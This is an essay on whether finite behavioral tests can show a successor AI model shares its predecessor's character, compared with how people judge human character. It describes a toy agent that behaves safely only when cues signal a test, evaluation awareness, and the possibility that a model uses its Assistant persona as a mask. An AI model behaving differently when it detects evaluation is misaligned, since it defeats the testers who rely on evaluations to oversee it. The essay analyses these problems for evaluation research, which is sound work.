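# Does the argument that tests cannot show two AI models to be behaviorally equivalent prove too much, since it also applies to human character?

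## The argument from finite tests and the objection from human character

According to the untestability argument, no finite set of tests can establish that two trained models behave alike on all inputs. The parity objection is that people also judge one another's character from a limited amount of behavior, without looking into anyone's brain. Many of those judgments seem good, so an argument that would rule them out must contain a mistake. The question matters in practice because developers regularly replace a model with a successor model trained toward the same described character, and someone then has to decide whether the character carried over.

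### Models, training and dispositions

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. It contains a long list of numbers, often billions of them, called parameters. The program uses the incoming text and the parameters to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The same input can therefore produce different outputs on different runs. Strictly speaking, a model's behavior on a given input is a probability distribution over outputs, and a single run is one sample from it.

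A developer sets a model's parameters by starting from random numbers and running a training procedure over an enormous body of text. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the program gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it might continue with an answer, or with more questions, as though the text were an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations or outputs that human raters have scored. The developer usually has a description of a character in mind at this stage (honest, helpful, unwilling to assist with crimes) and adjusts the parameters toward outputs that fit it.

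The developer can print out every parameter of the finished model. But the developer can't, at least at present, tell from the parameters how the model will respond to any odd request a user might type, and so runs tests.

A disposition is what a person or system would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Character here means a fairly stable set of dispositions that we describe with trait words such as "honest" or "patient". It tolerates exceptions, so someone can tell a lie and still be an honest person. Behavioral equivalence is much stricter, because it requires two systems to give the same outputs, or the same distribution of outputs, for every possible input. It therefore covers all of their dispositions, and a tester will only ever observe a few of them.

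### The untestability argument

In numbered steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Any set of tests examines two models on a finite number of inputs.
2. The possible inputs are far more numerous than any set of tests could cover.
3. Agreement on the tested inputs does not entail agreement on the untested ones.
4. Behavioral equivalence requires agreement on all inputs, tested and untested.
5. Therefore no set of tests can establish that two trained models are behaviorally equivalent.

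Premise 2 says "far more numerous" and not "infinite" because a model that accepts text up to some maximum length has a finite number of possible inputs. On paper, then, someone could try them all. But suppose the model works with 50,000 different tokens. The number of inputs just 20 tokens long, about one sentence, is 50,000 to the power of 20, or roughly 10^94. A tester who had tried a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^27 of them. (And one try per input wouldn't be enough, since each try is only a single draw from a distribution.)

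The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is easy to defend. For any model and any set of tests, we can imagine a second model that differs from the first only in its output on one untested input. The two models get the same results on every test in the set. We can call what separates them a hidden difference. A theorem about very simple computing machines shows the same thing. For any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a further experiment would distinguish from it.

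The theorem, however, depends on the tester not knowing how complicated the machine might be. If the tester knows the maximum number of internal states that either of two such machines can have, and can reset them between trials, a long enough finite experiment will settle whether they are equivalent. A finite experiment is enough in that case because the tester already knows what sort of machines they are.

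The nearest formal statement for AI models comes from Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a preprint about whether tests can verify that a model is aligned, meaning that its behavior follows the intended norms everywhere and not just in the tests. The evaluator sees the model's behavior on a finite set of interaction histories, written H_E, inside the set H of all possible histories. A hypothesis θ about the model fixes what it would do, as a distribution over actions, on every history in H. The theorem has three assumptions:

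- the evaluator observes behavior only on H_E;
- the model's behavior may depend on cues that correlate with the presence of a test;
- there are two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, that coincide on H_E and diverge outside it.

It follows that P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that the evaluation could produce. The probability of any tested history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's responses, averaged over the cues. If the responses have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, then the history does too. Therefore, no decision rule that uses only the data can distinguish θ from θ′ better than guessing.

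In a toy example from the same paper, an agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid that contains deadly lava tiles. The evaluator uses 1,000 layouts, all with blue guardrails around the bridge. One agent avoids lava under all conditions. Another can navigate only by the guardrails. A third measures the density of the guardrails, takes the safe path when it is above 0.9, and otherwise cuts across the lava to save steps. All three cross safely in the evaluator's layouts. In deployment, guardrails are present only half the time, and only the first agent is still reliable.

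The theorem proves less than the word "theorem" might suggest, because its third assumption grants that a hidden difference is possible, and the conclusion follows in a couple of lines. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, denies that behavioral tests are uninformative, and notes that the gap exists when nothing else constrains behavior outside the tests. The paper also deals with identifying the alignment of one model, not with comparing two. The reasoning extends easily to a comparison, with θ describing the old model and θ′ its successor, but the same condition applies. Neither the theorem nor the five numbered steps give any reason to think that two particular models differ somewhere, or any estimate of how likely that is.

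### Proving too much

Philosophers say that an argument proves too much when the same reasoning, applied to another case, leads to a plainly false conclusion. This refutes the argument, because good reasoning would hold in both cases. In the standard example, the medieval philosopher Anselm argued that God must exist, because God is the greatest conceivable being and it is greater to exist than not to. Gaunilo, a monk of the same period, replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island.

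Gaunilo's reply doesn't show which step in Anselm's argument is wrong. Objections of this kind usually don't, and they can succeed without doing so, but only if the reasoning is the same in both cases and the second conclusion is false. People also use the phrase "proving too much" loosely. Mizrahi (2013), in *On Proving Too Much*, distinguishes at least three interpretations of the charge and urges anyone who makes it to consider which one they mean. The parity objection is the kind described above, a parallel argument with an unacceptable conclusion.

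The argument from finite tests can also be applied to human character. Suppose a firm's bookkeeper retires after twenty years, and the owner hires a replacement and says after a year that the new bookkeeper is as honest as the old one. The owner has seen each of them in a finite number of situations. They could face far more, including a gambling debt in the same week as an unlocked safe, and good conduct so far does not entail good conduct then. By the same reasoning, the owner cannot establish that the two bookkeepers are equally honest, and nobody can establish anything of the kind about anybody. But surely owners sometimes do know this from references, a trial period and a year of accounts that add up, without examining anyone's brain.

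A defender of the untestability argument can answer in three ways.

One response is to accept the conclusion for humans too. Perhaps the owner hasn't established it, and people who trust their colleagues are taking a risk that usually turns out well. How hard this is to accept depends on what "establish" means. If it means "prove, so that no other possibility remains", the conclusion is easy to accept, since few people thought that a year of tidy accounts proves what someone would do in every conceivable situation. But if it means "give good enough grounds to believe and to act on", the conclusion is very hard to accept, because we would have to give up most of what we think we know about our friends.

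Another answer is to find a difference between people and models that affects how safely one can infer unobserved behavior from observed behavior. Running on neurons rather than chips does not, by itself, make that inference safer or riskier. A relevant difference might change the prior, which is the probability one gives to a hidden difference in behavior before seeing any test results, or it might change how much evidence a good result provides.

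The remaining answer is to weaken the original conclusion from "tests can never establish equivalence" to something like "tests alone give weaker support for sameness in models than they do in people". This version would not undermine the owner's judgment, but it would need more support than the five steps provide, because none of them concerns the strength of the evidence.

I think the ambiguity in "establish" creates a problem for both sides. On the strict reading, which requires entailment, the five steps are sound, but so is the parallel argument about bookkeepers, so the objector can't call its conclusion absurd. On the looser reading, which requires only good grounds, the conclusion about bookkeepers is absurd, but the five steps don't support the conclusion about models, because tests can give good grounds for a claim without entailing it. A defender who wants to say that tests give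 poor grounds for trusting a successor model therefore needs some further fact about models.

### The nearest published forms

The parity objection, in exactly this form, is hard to find in print. Two works come close, and each has a somewhat different target.

In the peer-reviewed article *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold automated decision tools to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Even sincere reasons don't reveal how the judge's brain weighed one factor against another. We ask people to explain their decisions in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues think we should ask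 the same of machines, without insisting on a view of their inner workings. They think the strictness of the standard should depend on the stakes of the decision, not on who or what makes it, though they allow for a stricter standard if AI becomes significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

All of this concerns whether anyone can get an adequate explanation of a decision, not whether two decision-makers have the same character. Two judges could explain their rulings equally well and still differ in how they would treat a defendant who had insulted them. So even if the article is entirely right, it doesn't follow that tests can show two models to be alike. The parity objection shares only the form of the article's complaint, which is that critics demand something of machines that they don't demand of people. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply to that complaint in *Algorithmic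 and human decision making* by defending a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situations. Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is at least stable and uniform across people.

The other work is a 2026 position paper, *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*. Its author posted it without peer review, so it deserves less weight as an authority, though its argument may still be good. The paper criticizes mechanistic interpretability, the research program that tries to explain a model's behavior by working out what its internal parts do. It argues that no science has that kind of understanding of any comparably complex living system. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how they work, and society puts people into high-stakes roles based on behavioral evaluation,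 "not brain scans". The paper attributes the demand for more from AI to "human exceptionalism". AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues similarly that people struggle to explain their own thinking faithfully, so a step-by-step account of a model's reasoning is a lot to expect.

The remark about brain scans comes close to the parity objection but falls short of it, because someone can give up on mechanistic understanding and still doubt that a given set of tests shows two models to be alike. The paper's own proposal leaves room for that doubt. It calls for a benchmark that compares methods of understanding models by how well they predict under four sets of conditions of increasing difficulty, the hardest being transfer from one model to another. That design would have little point if success under familiar conditions guaranteed success under unfamiliar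 ones.

The paper also adds to the objection a positive reason for treating people and models alike. It cites evidence that brains and language models work on shared principles, including a correlation of 0.79 between the two in next-word prediction. But a general resemblance between models and brains doesn't show that any two models are similarly honest, or that good behavior in tests predicts good behavior elsewhere as well for models as it does for people.

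### What a judge of the objection has to decide

Whether the parity objection succeeds turns on these questions:

1. Does the person who compares two models claim that they are exactly the same on all inputs, or only that they share a trait such as honesty? The bookkeeper's employer claimed only the second.
2. How good are people at judging human character? If they are much worse at it than they believe, the "absurd" conclusion about humans starts to look less absurd.
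3. Do humans share an evolved nature that makes it safe to generalize from a little behavior, and does it cover the traits in question?
4. What do two trained models have in common? They may have a common cause of their own, such as the same base model or much of the same training text.
5. Did training shape the models to look right to evaluators, and can a model recognize that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason (evaluation awareness)? People on probation behave well too.
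6. What feedback do people and models receive after the first judgment, and does it expose mistakes or correct them?
7. What does a mistaken judgment cost in each case? The same evidence can be enough for hiring one bookkeeper and too little for a system that millions of people use.
8. What evidence can testers gather about models that nobody can gather about people, who do not come with a printout of their parameters or in copies that one can test a million times?

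## Decide what is being claimed, exact sameness or a shared trait

Someone who reports that a successor model "behaves the same" as the model it replaces could mean any of three things:

1. Exact sameness: the two models are behaviorally equivalent, so their behavior matches on every possible input.
2. Sameness within limits: on a stated range of inputs, such as questions from a bank's customers, the two models' behavior differs by no more than a stated tolerance.
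3. A shared trait: both models are honest, say, though they may differ in other ways and may each slip occasionally.

Two models that behaved exactly alike would match on the bank customers' questions and be equally honest. But models that match on those questions could still differ in honesty when they negotiate a contract, and two honest models could differ on nearly every one of the questions because one gives long, cautious answers and the other short, blunt ones.

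The support for a claim also comes in different strengths. Besides proof, which rules out every other possibility, there is knowledge in the everyday sense, a true belief held on good grounds. High probability requires only that the claim is very likely given the evidence. (Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery will very probably lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows it before the draw.)

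The parity objection has force when people can support a kind of claim about one another to a certain degree, and someone denies, merely because tests are finite, that the same kind of claim about models can be supported to that degree.

| Claim | Proof | Knowledge | High probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sameness on every input | No bite: tests can't prove it of models or of people | No bite: nobody claims to know it of two people | No bite: it is very unlikely of any two people |
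| Sameness within a tolerance on a stated range | No bite: out of reach unless tests cover the whole range | Bites: employers often seem to know this about two people in the same job | Bites: ordinary for people, and for models a tester can calculate a bound |
| A shared trait such as honesty | No bite: tests can't prove it of models or of people | Bites: we often seem to know that two friends are both honest | Bites: even someone who denies that we know it will usually grant that it is likely |

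The number of possible inputs matters in the top row. There are about 10^94 possible inputs of 20 tokens, and a million tests would cover only one in 10^88 of them. Most of those inputs are gibberish. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), a paper about checking which model a company's servers are running, points out that language usually gives significant probability to only a few tokens at each position. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each of the 20 positions, there would be 10^20 sensible inputs, and a million tests would cover one in 100 trillion of them.

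Equivalence can sometimes be proved without testing. If two models have identical parameters, and identical software runs them with the same settings, then their behavior is identical too. For two different networks, proof is much harder. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the middle claim precise by requiring the outputs of the two networks to differ by less than ε for every input x in an agreed set. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, deciding whether some x violates this requirement is NP-complete, and proving that none does is coNP-complete. A proposed x is easy to check, but no known method can quickly find one, or prove that there is none, in every case.

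### What a run of clean tests can show

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the statistician Hanley's rule of three. If something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n.

To see where the 3 comes from, suppose a model gives a dishonest answer with probability p on each test. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A higher p makes a clean run less likely, so we look for the value at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to 5%:

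(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Three thousand clean tests therefore put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate, while twenty put it at 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds for these series ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

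The number of possible inputs doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. Three thousand random tests give the same bound whether there are a billion possible inputs or 10^94, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. So the enormous count that defeats exact sameness has no force against the claim that a model rarely fails in the kind of situation that the tests came from. The rule also works for comparisons. If two models each pass 3,000 tests, each has a failure rate between zero and about 1 in 1,000, so their rates can't be further apart than that. (With two bounds at 95% each, we can be at least 90% confident that both hold.)

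The 95% describes the method, in that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound is a different quantity that depends on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends building a prior from all the available information, partly because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. After 3,000 tests with no failures, one common neutral prior gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 3,000, and another gives about 1 in 6,000.

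The rule holds only if the tests are independent. Asking 30 questions in 100 wordings each is much closer to running 30 independent tests than 3,000, and 30 tests with no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 10.

The bound also holds only if the tests come from the same situations as later use, in the same proportions. Suppose the bank's tests contain only routine questions, but a tenth of later requests come from users who want help explaining a loss to an investor. If the model lies in half of those cases, its failure rate in use is at least 5%, which is fifty times the bound. Passing a million more routine tests would lower the bound to about 3 in a million, but the failure rate in use would still be at least 5%.

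*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on software that flags AI-written text, corrects its error bound for a change in distribution by adding the total variation distance between the old distribution and the new one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the bank's case it is 10 percentage points, because a tenth of later use consists of requests that never came up in the tests. The corrected bound of 10.1% is valid but not very helpful, and the bank could calculate it only if it knew the distance in advance. According to the paper, a small sample from later use can't certify the distance unless something restricts what the documents might be like.

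Developers can narrow the gap with a beta test, which is a trial release to a limited number of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats this as a partial remedy, since it doesn't deal with changes in use over time. (The paper adds that clean tests can miss failures even when there is no gap at all, because later use is often orders of magnitude larger.)

Agreement on one range of inputs may also be weak evidence of agreement on another. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates how much of the measurable variation in behavior is specific to each model and how much is shared across models. The model-specific share is about 0.04 for capability, since models largely struggle with the same subjects, and about 0.97 for evaluations of how models act as agents. A tester who found that two models struggled with the same exam subjects would learn very little about whether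 they would act alike as agents.

If a hidden difference shows up only in situations the tests never include, Bayes' theorem implies that clean results leave its odds unchanged. A tester who first thought such a difference was one-tenth as likely as no difference should still think so after a million clean tests.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If a bookkeeper works for 250 days without stealing anything, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 250 on the daily chance of theft, which is compatible with three thefts in the following year. Owners who trust a bookkeeper after one clean year don't expect anywhere near that many. So their confidence must come partly from other sources, such as the bookkeeper's references and what they already believe about people. A defender of the untestability argument can then ask whether we have an equally good prior for models, though that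 question goes beyond the five steps.

### Whether the strict argument is harmless for humans

When we call two people honest, we don't claim that they would act alike in every situation. If a friend asks about their dull novel, one honest person says that it is dull, and another praises the dialogue and doesn't mention the rest. A defender of the untestability argument can therefore accept that no amount of observation shows two people to be behaviorally equivalent, and still call both of them honest. So the parity objection fails against the strict version of the argument.

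The objector can reply that hardly anyone cares about the strict version. A successor that matched the old model on every input would be no improvement, so the developer doesn't want exact sameness. People bring up the argument to draw conclusions about honesty or safety, and for those traits its conclusion about humans is no longer harmless.

This reply is fair, and Santos-Grueiro's paper shows how the argument can extend to a trait, in that case alignment. The paper counts an alignment hypothesis as verifiable only if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of test data. This standard is close to proof, and it requires more than establishing the trait. Several hypotheses could fit the data and differ in untested situations, yet all describe aligned models. A tester who only wants to know whether the model is aligned needn't choose between them. The worrying case is a hypothesis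 that fits the data but describes a misaligned model. We can always imagine one, just as we can for any bookkeeper, so the tester needs to know how likely it is.

The paper grants that tests can place bounds on compliance within a stated range of situations, which is the middle claim. But it would be a mistake to read "not verifiable" as "we have no good reason to believe it", and the parity objection succeeds against anyone who does so only because tests are finite.

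But a trait is more than a low failure rate. Someone who steals only when certain that nobody will find out may have a perfect record, and we wouldn't call them honest. An honest bookkeeper wouldn't steal from the safe if it were left unlocked, even if that never happens. So a clean record supports the trait only if we assume that behavior in situations we haven't seen resembles behavior in those we have. People constantly make this assumption about each other, and how safe it is depends partly on how consistent human traits are. Whether it is as safe for models is a separate question.

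### One character over time or the same character in two

Most everyday judgments of character are about one person over time. My neighbor paid back the money I lent her, so I expect her to pay me back if I lend her money again. She will still have the same brain, much the same habits and many of the same memories. I call this stable character, as opposed to shared character, which is a claim about two individuals, such as the retired bookkeeper and the replacement.

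Predicting how the neighbor will behave next month is like predicting how the old model will behave next month. The model may even be easier to predict, because its parameters stay the same unless someone changes them, while the neighbor might lose her job or fall in with different friends. The requests that users send to the model may still change, however. A successor model has different parameters, so it should be compared with the replacement bookkeeper. The most convincing examples of knowing someone's character, such as knowing a friend of thirty years, therefore don't transfer directly to successor models.

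If the owner has good grounds for thinking the old bookkeeper honest, and separate good grounds for thinking the new one honest, then the owner has good grounds for thinking they share the trait. But the owner can't count the old bookkeeper's twenty years of work as evidence about the new one unless something connects the two. Perhaps the old bookkeeper trained the new one, or the same careful agency chose both. Similarly, when a developer releases a successor model, the old model's years of good conduct are evidence about the new one only to the extent that something connects them, such as a common base model or similar training.

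This is easy to overlook when both models carry the same product name, because users then think of them as one assistant that has received an update. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), a study of transitions between GPT models, notes that the problem of keeping a persona consistent during updates has received limited attention.

### What the character belongs to

So far I have spoken simply of "the model's" character, but the same parameters can produce strikingly different behavior. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report their own experiment on the language model Qwen 3 32B. They loaded a conversation in which the assistant had gradually come to present itself as conscious, then asked "who are you?" ten times. All ten answers described the model as a "ghost in the machine". When they slightly altered the intermediate results stored for the model's side of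 the conversation and asked again, all ten answers described it as a "language model". The parameters and the visible text were the same in both cases. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary.

Some researchers conclude that a model has no character of its own. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticize claims that AI systems secretly scheme against people, partly because they think models lack a "unique character or personality" and take on whatever role a prompt suggests. They compare a model to an accomplished actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster is no evidence of what the actor wants or does off stage. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) calls even this comparison too generous, because an actor studies one part in advance, while a language model never commits to one. At each point a distribution of characters is consistent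 with the conversation so far, and each new token narrows it. If this is right, it might make no sense to ask whether two models have the same character, because neither has one of its own.

But actors do have characters off stage, and their friends learn about them by seeing how they behave when they aren't playing a part. The nearest equivalent for a model is the assistant as normally prompted, meaning the parameters together with the developer's usual instructions and settings, answering ordinary requests. Testers can observe how it tends to behave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make a similar distinction. They treat the Assistant as a character that the language model simulates and that later training refines, and they think it sensible to attribute values to the character even if it may be a mistake to attribute them to the language model itself. They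 aren't sure how complete this picture is. If the language model has aims of its own and only uses the Assistant as a mask, the Assistant's honesty is a poor guide to what the language model might do.

There is also some evidence that much of the assistant stays in place when it plays a part. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they compared the character's action with what the same model did when given the character's name, location and memories but not its personality or goals. Another model rated how forceful each action was on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force or deception. The personality moved the rating in the direction it called for in fewer than one in five decisions. Where the personality and the model's default differed, the default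 was more cautious. Throughout, the characters could describe themselves accurately in interviews.

A five-step scale is coarse, so different actions can get the same rating. All six models also pulled the stories toward cooler, flatter plots that left the central conflict unresolved. The models may therefore have shown a tendency that assistants share through their roles, rather than the character of a particular assistant. Still, a tendency that shows through different roles is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is only whatever part it is playing.

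Beckmann and Butlin offer an explanation that distinguishes superficial roles from deeper personas, which affect behavior across many unrelated topics. An assistant merely playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed much further into being Voldemort does not. They also cite a study that prompted three models to play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. Accounting for 70% of the variation between roles took 4 dimensions in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third. The largest dimension ran from roles close to the ordinary assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. This is one study of fairly small models, but it suggests that the roles differ in a limited number of ways.

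A model can still switch from the assistant to another character. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that normally helpful models sometimes go "off the rails" and adopt evil alter egos or encourage users' delusions. So a tester who attributes the character to the assistant should also check how easily the model stops acting as the assistant.

Philosophers disagree about which of these things, if any, has a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character in a conversation can have a continuing psychology even if several models take turns producing it, as long as the same psychological patterns keep predicting what it does. If the second view also holds between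 conversations, a character could survive the move to a successor model. But a tester would still have to check whether expectations formed on the old model hold for the new one. Asking the model is unlikely to help, because its answer may depend on how someone set it up. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares variants of the same models that conceive of themselves differently, such as the weights (the parameters), a single instance or a whole family of models.

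Judging the parity objection requires deciding which inputs the equivalence claim covers, but not whether the things being compared have minds. A claim about a model's parameters covers its behavior under every possible prompt, including prompts that tell it to be a villain, so it is close to a claim of exact sameness. Tests can support a claim about the assistant as normally prompted, as long as the developer keeps the usual instructions the same when it replaces the model. If the developer also rewrites the instructions, the tests measure the combined effect of both changes. If a business customer replaces the instructions with its own, the claim no longer covers the behavior that customer's users will see.

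## Check how well people judge human character

The parity objection depends on people being mostly right when they call one another honest or patient. For that, people must have dispositions that last and carry over from one kind of situation to another, and others must be able to detect them. Psychologists have studied these questions for about a century, and only some of their findings support the objection.

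### Stability over the years

To measure how stable personality is, psychologists give the same people the same kind of test twice, some years apart, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the first scores predict the second perfectly, so everyone keeps their place in the ranking, while a correlation of 0 means the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

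*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) compiled 3,217 of these correlations from 152 studies that followed people over time. With 6.7 years between tests, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Correlations were lower when the gap was longer. *Personality stability and change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) did the same for studies published since 2005, which covered 178,503 people. It also found that rankings become more stable with age, but with little further increase after 25.

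A correlation is easier to picture as a bet. Suppose you pick two people at random and bet that whoever scored higher the first time will score higher again. If the scores follow a bell curve, your chance of winning is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. You would win 60% of the time with a correlation of 0.31 and about three times in four with 0.74, compared with half the time if you guessed by coin toss.

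So an adult's personality is a fairly good guide to their personality seven years later. This helps the objector defend judgments that one person's character is stable, such as my judgment that my neighbor will pay me back again. It doesn't help much with judgments that two people have the same character, such as the owner's about the two bookkeepers. The correlations also show only how people rank relative to each other. If everyone became less honest by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would still be 1. And most personality tests are questionnaires, so part of what stays stable may be how people describe themselves.

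### Honesty in different situations

A bookkeeper might be scrupulous with the accounts every year and lie to her husband every year. Her behavior would be stable in each situation but inconsistent across the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* distinguishes this stability from cross-situational consistency. We seem to imply both when we describe someone with a word like "honest".

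In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat in several settings. Maller, who reanalyzed the correlations from their five-year project, described it as one of the most extensive ever carried out on character. Children who cheated on a test were at best modestly more likely to cheat at a game. Helzer, Furr and colleagues, in *Agreement on the perception of moral character* (2014), say that this result led psychologists to abandon the study of moral character and look instead for circumstances that make the average person behave better or worse. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research on personality traits and concluded that a trait measure rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. At a correlation of 0.3, if two people are compared, the one who scores higher on the trait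 will show more of it in that situation 60% of the time.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these findings to argue against character itself, a position known as situationism. If most people had virtues such as honesty or compassion, they argued, careful experiments would show most people behaving accordingly over time and across situations. The experiments don't show this, so Harman and Doris concluded that most people lack those virtues. Doris wrote, "To put things crudely, people typically lack character." Both allow that people may have much narrower traits, tied to particular kinds of situation.

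Upton notes that the philosophical debate relies heavily on three experiments, and that such experiments usually vary circumstances that look trivial. In one, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk across campus. Students who had been told they were late were much less likely to stop. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, ordinary volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because a man in a laboratory coat told them to go on. In the third, the Stanford Prison Experiment, students played guards and prisoners. Its methods have since drawn serious criticism.

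Helzer and colleagues object that a situation's strong effect on behavior is not by itself evidence against character. Suppose being late makes everyone half as likely to stop for the slumped man. The kinder students may still stop more often than the others, and this difference between people is the test of whether kindness is a trait.

That answers the claim that traits don't exist, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on them. The man in the doorway needs someone to stop, and it doesn't help him that the student hurrying past is kinder than average. An owner who leaves the safe open wants to know whether the bookkeeper will steal, and knowing that most people would be more tempted only partly answers that question.

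### How averages raise a correlation

Another reply to Mischel and the situationists is that they looked for consistency in single acts, whereas trait words describe how someone usually behaves. Very sociable people have many quiet moments, but their average sociability changes little from week to week. Seymour Epstein made this point about averages in 1979.

Suppose that we score every act for honesty, and that each score is the sum of a part due to the person and a part due to the circumstances. We choose the scale so that the total variance, a measure of how much scores differ, is 1. If two acts by the same person in different situations correlate at r, the person's part has variance r and the circumstances have variance 1 − r. When we average k acts, the person's part stays as it is, because it is the same in every act. The circumstances partly cancel out, and their variance shrinks to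 (1 − r)/k. The correlation between the averages of two separate sets of k acts is therefore

r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

Let r be 0.2, which is within Mischel's limit. The correlation is 0.2 for single acts (k = 1), 0.56 for averages of five acts, and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or 0.83, for averages of twenty. Going from one act to twenty raises the chance of winning the bet from 56% to 81%, although single acts are no more predictable than before. The same data can therefore show that single acts are inconsistent and that people differ reliably in their average behavior.

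But the average of twenty acts has a correlation of only 0.41 with one further act, and however many acts we observe, the correlation can't rise above the square root of r, which is 0.45. Even after a lifetime of observation, we would win the bet only about 65% of the time. The reply therefore works for predicting how a colleague will behave over the next year, but hardly at all for predicting what they will do on the day the safe is left open.

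The formula also assumes that the acts come from a mixture of situations. Suppose instead that acts in the same kind of situation correlate at 0.5 and acts in different kinds at 0.2. An owner who watches a bookkeeper for a thousand routine days will learn very accurately how she behaves on such days, but part of what the owner learns applies only to them. The correlation between average conduct on routine days and average conduct in another kind of situation can't exceed 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, even if both averages are measured perfectly. The bank that tested its model only on routine questions had the same problem.

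### Whether observers agree

Even if people have consistent traits, their acquaintances might not be able to see those traits. Helzer and colleagues tested this by asking students and members of the public to rate themselves on 41 statements about six moral traits, such as "Tells the truth". Friends, relatives and coworkers then rated the same people. The final sample had 173 people who rated themselves and 493 informants who rated them.

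People's ratings of their own overall moral character correlated at 0.36 with an informant's ratings, and two informants' ratings correlated with each other at 0.24. The second figure matters more here because it compares two outside observers. Informants agreed most about temperance (0.35), which covers things like overindulging, and least about honesty (0.09). Two acquaintances whose ratings correlate at 0.09 would agree about 53% of the time on which of two people is more honest.

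That result is awkward for the objector, because the parity objection usually relies on honesty. But it shouldn't be given too much weight. Each person nominated their own informants, most of whom presumably thought well of them, and when nearly everyone gets a high mark, there is little ranking to agree on. Different people also had different informants, and one informant's 4 out of 5 may be another's 5. An owner who has worked with both bookkeepers doesn't have that problem. Informants' ratings of overall character also correlated at 0.36 among members of the public but at only 0.08 among students, and Helzer and colleagues can't say for certain why.

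Other studies are more encouraging. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* collects studies of honesty-humility, a personality factor that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Self-ratings and ratings by others correlated at between 0.52 and 0.54 among students who knew each other well, and at between 0.43 and 0.50 in more varied groups. But these figures measure agreement between self-ratings and others' ratings, which in Helzer and colleagues' study was also higher than agreement between two informants. The factor is also broader than honesty, and Helzer and colleagues report that earlier research found much less agreement about sincerity than about its other parts. Sincerity is harder for acquaintances to judge than greed, because they can see whether someone buys expensive watches but can't tell a successful lie from the truth.

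Raters can also agree and both be wrong, for example because they share a stereotype or have heard the same rumor. Helzer and colleagues checked whether raters were just giving high marks to people they liked, and found that accounting for liking made almost no difference. Westra adds that agreement grows as people get to know someone better, which is hard to explain if raters rely only on stereotypes.

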